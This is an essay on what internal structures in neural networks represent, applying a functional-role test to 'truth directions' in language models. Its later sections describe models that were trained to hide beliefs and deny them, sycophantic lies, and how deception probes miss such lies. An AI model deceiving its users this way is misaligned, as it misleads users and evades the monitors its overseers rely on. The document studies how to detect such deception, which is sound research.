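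Fine-tuning can leave a structure intact while removing everything that responds to it. Suppose a model answers questions about distances between European cities, and a company freezes its middle layers and retrains the later ones so that the model can only draft contracts. Probes can still recover a map of Europe from the middle layers, but the later layers no longer respond to it.

On conceptual-role semantics, the map has lost most of its content because it no longer affects the model's reasoning or output, though it still has its old causes. On the other two accounts, the answer depends on whether the parts involved have kept their functions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, but an emu's vestigial wings no longer have the function of flight.

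If a corrupted file had destroyed the later layers, the model would be like the damaged gland. The map would still represent Europe, but the rest of the model would fail to use it. After deliberate retraining, the map is more like the emu's wings. Some philosophers count only recent selection when they assign functions, so that vestigial parts don't keep the functions they had in ancestors. If the retraining counts as recent selection here, it gave neither the map nor the layers that produce it a function involving distances.

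The frozen layers raise a further difficulty, because selection needs variation and their weights didn't vary. One proposal in the encyclopedia is that a part that doesn't vary keeps its function as long as it stays useful. The map is no longer useful, so on this proposal it has lost its function. A theorist who counts the whole history of selection would disagree, at least on Neander's account, because pretraining favoured layers that tracked where cities are.

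Whether the system has used the map depends on where its boundary lies in time as well as in space. If the question-answering model and the contract-drafting model are two stages of one system, that system once used the map, but if they are separate systems, the second has never used it. The company's plans also matter, because a map it means to reconnect next month is being stored for later use.

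Neander's account best explains why the map is still there, because pretraining rewarded the layers that produce it. But the missing consumers matter more for predicting what the contract-drafting model will do. Somebody who found the map with a probe and expected the model to plan a route would be wrong. A claim that a structure represents something is easier to test if it names the consumer, as in "this represents depth for the decoder".

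### Variables that only the program explains

Some states have no stable connection to anything in a system's input or output. For example, a program might raise a number to a power by repeated multiplication. It starts with a product of 1 and a counter set to the exponent, then repeatedly multiplies the product by the number and lowers the counter by one until the counter reaches zero.

| Counter | Product when calculating 3⁴ | Product when calculating 2⁵ |
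| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 27 | 16 |
| 0 | 81 | 32 |

When the counter is 2, the two runs have different inputs, products and final answers. Raising it to 3 changes the final answer from 81 to 243 in one run and from 32 to 64 in the other. A list of this state's causes and effects would therefore look like unrelated numbers. The counter represents how many multiplications are left, but we can see this only if we know the program.

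Millikan's account can still apply, since the consumer is the step that checks for zero, and that step works correctly only if the counter matches the number of multiplications left. But we would have to understand the program to identify that consumer. This supports Piantadosi and Hill's advice to examine how internal states relate to one another.

Some features of language models seem to behave like the counter. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed single features from one layer of Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts each, and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. Each removal gives an arrow in a space with one dimension per word. Scaling every arrow to length 1 gives the directions v₁ to vₙ, and their average agreement is

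C = (1 / n(n − 1)) · Σ ⟨vᵢ, vₖ⟩

where the sum covers all pairs of different contexts. C is 1 if removing the feature always pushes the scores in the same direction, and near 0 if the directions are unrelated.

Hoang and colleagues distinguished value-like features, which are tied to facts such as the country a city is in, from pointer-like features, which are tied to operations such as copying. Even value-like features rarely had one consistent effect. Among those with enough data, the effect was consistent for only 5 of 7,715 in one kind of sparse autoencoder, 14 of 1,167 in a second and 6 of 1,750 in a third. Others had effects that varied within a few dimensions, but most had no clear pattern.

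Of 239 pointer-like features, 159 fitted none of the method's categories. Among the other 80, 74 had diffuse effects and only three had a consistent direction. Still, removing nine of the pointer-like features together reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine comparable features left it at 93.6% on average. A feature that helps to copy a word will promote "apple" in one context and "car" in another, so no list of promoted words can describe it, though "copy the word that came next last time" could fit every case.

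The results come from one layer of a small model, and the researchers used different methods to select the two groups, so the comparison between the groups is only suggestive. The lack of consistent effects within each group is better supported.

Features may also not be the units in which a network computes. Suppose a network prices parcels by destination (home or abroad) and weight (light or heavy). We could describe its activations with one direction for each property or with four features, one for each kind of parcel. Both descriptions might reconstruct the activations perfectly. A sparse autoencoder may learn the four features, because it is trained to keep few features active at once and each parcel would then need only one. But if the next layer adds one charge for destination and another for weight, it computes with those two variables.

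We could tell the two descriptions apart if the autoencoder's training data contained no heavy parcels going abroad. The two-variable description would still predict their price, but the description with one feature for each kind of parcel would have no feature for them. Those features could still help with testing. If the network treats all parcels of one kind alike, a tester can check one parcel of each kind instead of thousands.

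A system may behave as though it knows something that no structure inside it represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett reported a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description predicted the program's moves well, but the program contained no explicit rule to that effect. The tendency came from many calculations about other things. A language model could likewise behave as though it were pursuing a goal without any structure that represents the goal, so failing to find such a structure in its activations would not rule out the behaviour.

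## A functional-role test, applied to truth directions in language models

A functional-role test starts with a hypothesis about what a structure represents, then uses a series of checks to see whether the structure has the causes and effects that this content would require. The test is narrower than the general framework Barez and colleagues propose for evaluating claims about a network's mechanisms, since it concerns only what a structure represents for the rest of the network.

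Truth is a good case for trying the functional-role test. Several groups have found directions in language models' activations that separate true statements from false ones, and some hope to build lie detectors from them.

### The procedure

Suppose a model answers emails for a shop, and a direction in one of its middle layers seems to represent whether the customer is angry. The test has eight checks.

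1. **Name the vehicle, the content and the task in advance.** The claim might be that the projection onto this direction, at the end of the email, represents the customer's anger, and that the model uses it to decide whether to apologise. The researcher also lists rival contents, such as "the email has many exclamation marks". The claim passes if it predicts results that might not occur. If it predicts nothing definite, there is nothing to test yet. This check stops researchers from fitting the content to the results afterwards.
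2. **Compare the probe with the input and with an untrained network.** The probe should beat both a simple classifier that sees only the email's words and a probe on the same network with random weights. If it does, training has made anger easier to read. If it doesn't, the direction may still represent anger, but the probe is no evidence of it. This guards against crediting the network with what the wording gives away.
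3. **Identify the readers.** Some later component should respond to the direction, for example by making "sorry" more likely. A pass gives the content a consumer. A fail suggests that the direction is a by-product, although the search may have missed a reader. This guards against information that nothing uses.
4. **Remove the information.** The researcher removes everything that probes can read about anger, confirms this with new probes, and compares the damage with random removals of the same size. If only the replies to angry customers get worse, the model normally depends on the information. If nothing changes, the model either didn't need it or had a backup. This guards against dormant pathways that only steering activates.
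5. **Change the value.** Turning "calm" into "angry" should add an apology but leave the delivery date alone. If it does, later layers treat the direction as a sign of anger. If the reply becomes garbled or changes in unrelated ways, the direction has some influence but not this role. This guards against mistaking general damage for a meaningful effect.
6. **Correct the value when the model fails.** Suppose an angry customer got a cheerful reply, and the direction had the value for "calm". If setting it to "angry" produces an apology, a misrepresentation explains the failure. If not, the failure had another cause. This guards against a content so flexible that the structure can never be wrong.
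7. **Repeat with new inputs and tasks.** These might be emails in French, or decisions about refunds. A pass shows that one representation explains many kinds of behaviour, and a fail narrows the claim to the conditions in which it held. This guards against probes and alignment maps that work only on familiar examples.
8. **Compare rival contents.** A furious email may have no exclamation marks, and a delighted one may be full of them. The claim passes if the direction's value and effects both follow the anger. If they follow the punctuation, then punctuation is the better candidate, and if no available case separates the two, the content is undetermined between them. This guards against mistaking a correlate for the content.

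More data of the same kind may not distinguish between two rival hypotheses. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them and weighing them reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does.

### How researchers found truth directions

Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to predict whether statements are true. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the classifiers became less accurate on a set of common facts, falling from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they had trained on other negated sentences. The classifiers may have been detecting how closely the words were associated, which adding "not" hardly changes.

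Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no labels. It looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, as a probability of truth should. Levinstein and Herrmann found this method fragile too. They argued that many properties other than truth fit the same pattern, such as being believed by most Westerners.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used cleaner data, made up of short, uncontroversial statements about which countries cities are in, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger, along with negated and combined versions. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, the activations for true and false statements in each dataset formed visibly separate groups.

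Marks and Tegmark used patching to decide where to look for a vehicle. They gave a model some labelled examples followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a run with Toronto in place of Chicago. The model became more likely to answer "TRUE" when the replaced activation was at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or where the model was about to answer. They chose the end of the statement, where an activation can summarise the whole sentence.

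Their direction runs from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. By shifting activations along it during a run, they made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Directions found this way had larger effects than those found by logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate.

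The directions sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, so a probe trained on one set would get the other backwards, but in the 70-billion-parameter model both sets separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models develop more abstract concepts, of which truth may be one.

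### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when it would be useful to call such a structure a belief. They propose four conditions, which a structure can meet to varying degrees.

- **Accuracy.** What we decode from the structure is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
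- **Coherence.** The decoded values are logically consistent, stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to combinations of sentences. If the value for "Paris is in France" is high, the value for "Paris is not in France" should be low.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model tends to use the structure as a belief when it works out what to write.

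To illustrate use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. It normally recommends the umbrella. If pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it recommend the newspaper instead, the structure affects a decision as a belief would, even though no one has asked the model whether a statement is true.

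These four conditions cover much of the functional-role test. Accuracy is tested by decoding, coherence and uniformity by trying new inputs, and use by intervention. But the conditions don't fully rule out rival contents, which are other things the structure might represent instead of truth. Researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, where the true answer is also the one that scientists accept and that anyone can check online. Herrmann and Levinstein hope that the four conditions together will exclude such rivals, but a structure that represented "scientists accept this" could be accurate, largely coherent, uniform across subjects and useful for almost everything a model writes.

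Uniformity also matters less for representation than for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, because researchers need a method that works in domains where they don't already know the answers. A model could represent truth with one direction for statements about cities and another for statements about arithmetic, even though neither would be a general truth direction.

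### Reading more than the wording

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures how much of a probe's score the text alone could explain. The floor is the score of a classifier that sees only short sequences of letters and words, and the ceiling is the best possible score. The normalised score is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, the floor was near chance. On the number comparisons it was between 0.97 and 0.99, because a text classifier can predict the answer from the wording of the numbers. Training on one dataset and testing on another avoids this problem. A text classifier trained on number comparisons scored 0.49 on Spanish translations, no better than guessing, while the published probes reached 0.97. With a ceiling of 1, the normalised score is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94.

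Other well-known probes did worse on this check. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status scored between 0.94 and 0.98, but a classifier that was given only the conversation scored between 0.92 and 0.98.

A text-based baseline doesn't show what a probe could read from an untrained network. This matters more for number comparisons, where the text contains everything needed for the answer, than for cities. Without knowing geography, a reader can't tell from the words that Chicago isn't in Canada, and an untrained network's random weights contain no geography.

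### Readers and effects on the output

Marks and Tegmark's patching shows where in the text a change matters, but not which later components respond to the direction. They also asked the models to judge whether statements were true, which models seldom have to do in ordinary text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest a more general use for a truth direction. If true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, a model can predict the rest of a text better by inferring whether the statements so far are true. They trained a one-layer transformer on such data. It first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false, which reduced its loss.

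This gives truth directions a plausible function, but it also suggests that they could represent the reliability of the whole text rather than the truth of one sentence, since reliability may be what helps the model predict the next statement. Researchers could distinguish the two by putting a single false sentence in an otherwise accurate encyclopedia entry.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how truth directions affect factual answers. For each of 1,024 questions, they paired the right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a direction to one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the change in log P(right) − log P(wrong). Directions that worked for only one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, making the right answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. A general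 direction lowered it by 0.07, making the right answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. We need to compare effects this small with those of random directions of the same length before we can attribute them to truth.

The experiment also tests only loosely whether the direction represents truth. Adding the same vector throughout shifts right and wrong answers alike, so it isn't clear why this should favour the right answer. If a direction represents truth, changing its value for one statement should affect how the model treats that statement and what it infers from it. The reversed verdicts that Marks and Tegmark report fit this prediction better. The umbrella experiment would be a stronger test, because a verdict could also depend on a state that matters only when someone asks for a verdict.

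Ying and colleagues removed truth directions, but they measured the effect on new probes rather than on the model's answers. After removing one general direction, they could find another at right angles to it, and each of the first five separated true from false well in all their datasets. Removal would therefore be difficult, because taking out a single direction would leave others that later layers could use.

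None of these studies corrected the value along a truth direction in cases where the model was wrong. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, adding the directions had very little effect when the model initially preferred the wrong answer and the most effect when it was already confident of the right one. This is discouraging, but the experiment added the same vector to every question rather than correcting specific errors. A proper test would start with true statements that the model labels false and whose value along the direction also corresponds to "false". Changing that value to "true" should change the model's verdict and lead it to draw the right conclusions from the statement, while random changes of the same size should not.

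### New statements, instructions and lies

Whether a probe handles negation correctly depends partly on the layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. At layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on the original statements but scored close to 0 on negated ones, which means they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers ranked both kinds of statement correctly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

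Poulis and colleagues found that probes generalized less well when statements required counting. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, while a probe trained directly on the longer lists scored 0.82. Some information about truth was therefore available for the longer lists, but not along the direction the first probe had learned. Similarly, probes trained on single arithmetic operations did worse on two operations and worse still on three.

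Changing the instructions can also change which direction best separates true statements from false ones. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the best direction was almost at right angles to the one without the question. A claim about "the truth direction" therefore has to specify the layer and the prompt. The four models in this study had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and larger models may behave more uniformly.

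Ying and colleagues used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But they did badly, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

The score was also about 0.55 on a dataset in which the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as the lies in this dataset, because the user expected false ones. With these labels, a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and a probe for honesty in context should score near 1, so a score of about 0.55 fits neither.

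A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction. But they suggest that this direction may be a sum of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones affect the output. If so, the probe could be a good monitor without corresponding to anything that later layers use as a signal of truth.

Probes for deception do much worse on models that learned to lie in training than on models that lie because of a prompt. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something, such as an assumption about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. One widely used probe averages its readings over a model's reply. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. A new probe, which reads the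 model's activation as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

Part of the drop came from where the researchers set the threshold for calling something a lie. The older probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how its original developers set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of lies detected from at least 96% to 73.2%, with 1% false alarms. Across 31 models, however, detection of prompted lies generally improved with model capability.

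### True, likely, obedient or widely believed

Marks and Tegmark had already considered whether the direction represents how likely the text is, rather than whether it is true. For their statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that works on both sets therefore can't be measuring only how likely the text is.

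von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, made a more thorough comparison. They collected false answers from models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and true answers from the same models as ordinary assistants. They then presented both kinds as answers from the character, so that the prompt alone couldn't reveal which were true.

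Three further tests set truth against a single rival.

- **Likelihood.** Examples in the prompt rewarded wrong answers, which made the wrong answer more likely than the right one.
- **Character's belief.** The model played someone who privately held a false belief, but the prompt didn't tell it to express that belief.
- **Obedience.** The prompt asked for a sum in square brackets. The right answer came in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer obeyed the instruction.

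The table shows AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 1 means the probe followed truth, and in the last three columns a score near 0 means it followed the rival.

| What the probe trained on | Answers in character | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and false facts as plain text | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts as chat replies | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
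| Role-played honesty and deception | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus questions with orders to answer falsely | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first row shows a probe like Marks and Tegmark's. It handled unlikely truths well, but it almost always ranked a false statement that followed instructions above a true one that didn't. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests.

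The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its perfect score on obedience is not surprising, because its training data included questions where obeying the prompt meant giving the wrong answer. Its success with the characters is better evidence, because it was not trained on them. It scored at least 0.900 on their answers in all three models tested. The earlier failures were therefore due to the particular probes used. The model's activations do contain a direction that separates truth from obedience, even though most training data mix the two.

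There are probably other rivals. For Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three tests but scored only 0.171 on answers in character, so it must have been responding to something else. At least two rivals also remain for the new probe. It could be tracking the assistant's usual answer, which was the true one on every question because Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly. They did this to find out whether probes can recover knowledge that a model has but contradicts in character. The probe could also be tracking what is widely accepted, since most of the facts were.

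Different statements would separate these rivals.

| Statement | True | Widely believed | Usual answer from the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | No | Yes | No, if the model knows better |
| An obscure fact that the model gets wrong | Yes | No | No |

Researchers can use popular misconceptions to test whether the direction tracks truth or common belief. The model's own mistakes are harder to interpret. The assistant might deny a true statement on which the direction has the value for "false". The direction is then wrong if it represents "this is true", but right if it represents "the assistant would say this". The activation is the same under both interpretations, so no probe can distinguish them.

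An intervention might show whether later layers use the direction as a sign of truth or as a sign of what to say. Suppose we tell the model to mislead the user, then push its activations for a false statement along the direction towards "true". The model should become less likely to make the statement if later layers use the direction as a sign of truth, because misleading the user means avoiding true statements, and more likely if they use it as a sign of what to say. Herrmann and Levinstein make the related point that accurate beliefs would help a model to deceive as well as to inform.

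### The score

| Check | Result for truth directions |
| --- | --- |
| Claim named in advance | Partly passed. Studies name a direction, but the best one varies with the layer, the task and the prompt |
| Better than the input and an untrained network | Passed against the input for simple facts, but not for number comparisons. The comparison with an untrained network is missing |
| Readers identified | Partly passed. Patching located where changes matter, but not which components respond |
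| Removal harms the output | Not tried in these studies |
| Changes have the predicted effects | Partly passed. Models reversed their verdicts, but effects on factual answers were small and mixed |
| Correction repairs mistakes | Not tried in these studies |
| New inputs and tasks | Mixed. Probes transfer between simple facts but do badly on counting, sycophancy and trained lies |
| Rival contents | Partly passed. One probe separates truth from likelihood, a character's belief and obedience, but not from the assistant's usual answer |

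The best-supported claim is that some language models have directions from which we can read the truth of simple statements, and that changing activations along such directions can change whether a model labels a statement true or false. The evidence for a single direction that represents truth in general is much weaker. The most informative next experiment would combine von Klinski and colleagues' probe with interventions, because that probe best separates truth from the alternatives, but nobody has shown that the model uses the direction it finds.

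Even a direction that passed every check would leave open whether the model believes anything. A model playing a flat-earther might still have the value for "true" along that direction when it processes the statement that the Earth is round. We could credit that belief to the model, credit it only to the assistant the model usually plays, or deny that there is a single believer. Von Klinski and colleagues choose the assistant, and define a lie as something that contradicts what the assistant would normally say. Their motive is practical, since a falsehood can harm users whatever the model's internal reason for producing it.

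Cooney and colleagues point out that testing a lie detector requires models known to believe the opposite of what they say, and that establishing this is already a form of lie detection. They looked for the hidden belief in the models' written reasoning, which gave an advantage to a detector that reads the same reasoning. That detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. They conclude that current detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

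Failing the test wouldn't show that a model lacks beliefs, either. Herrmann and Levinstein note that many theories of belief don't require internal representations of truth. Decision theorists, for example, work out a person's beliefs from their preferences among bets. On such a theory, a model with no truth direction could still have beliefs if its choices were consistent enough.
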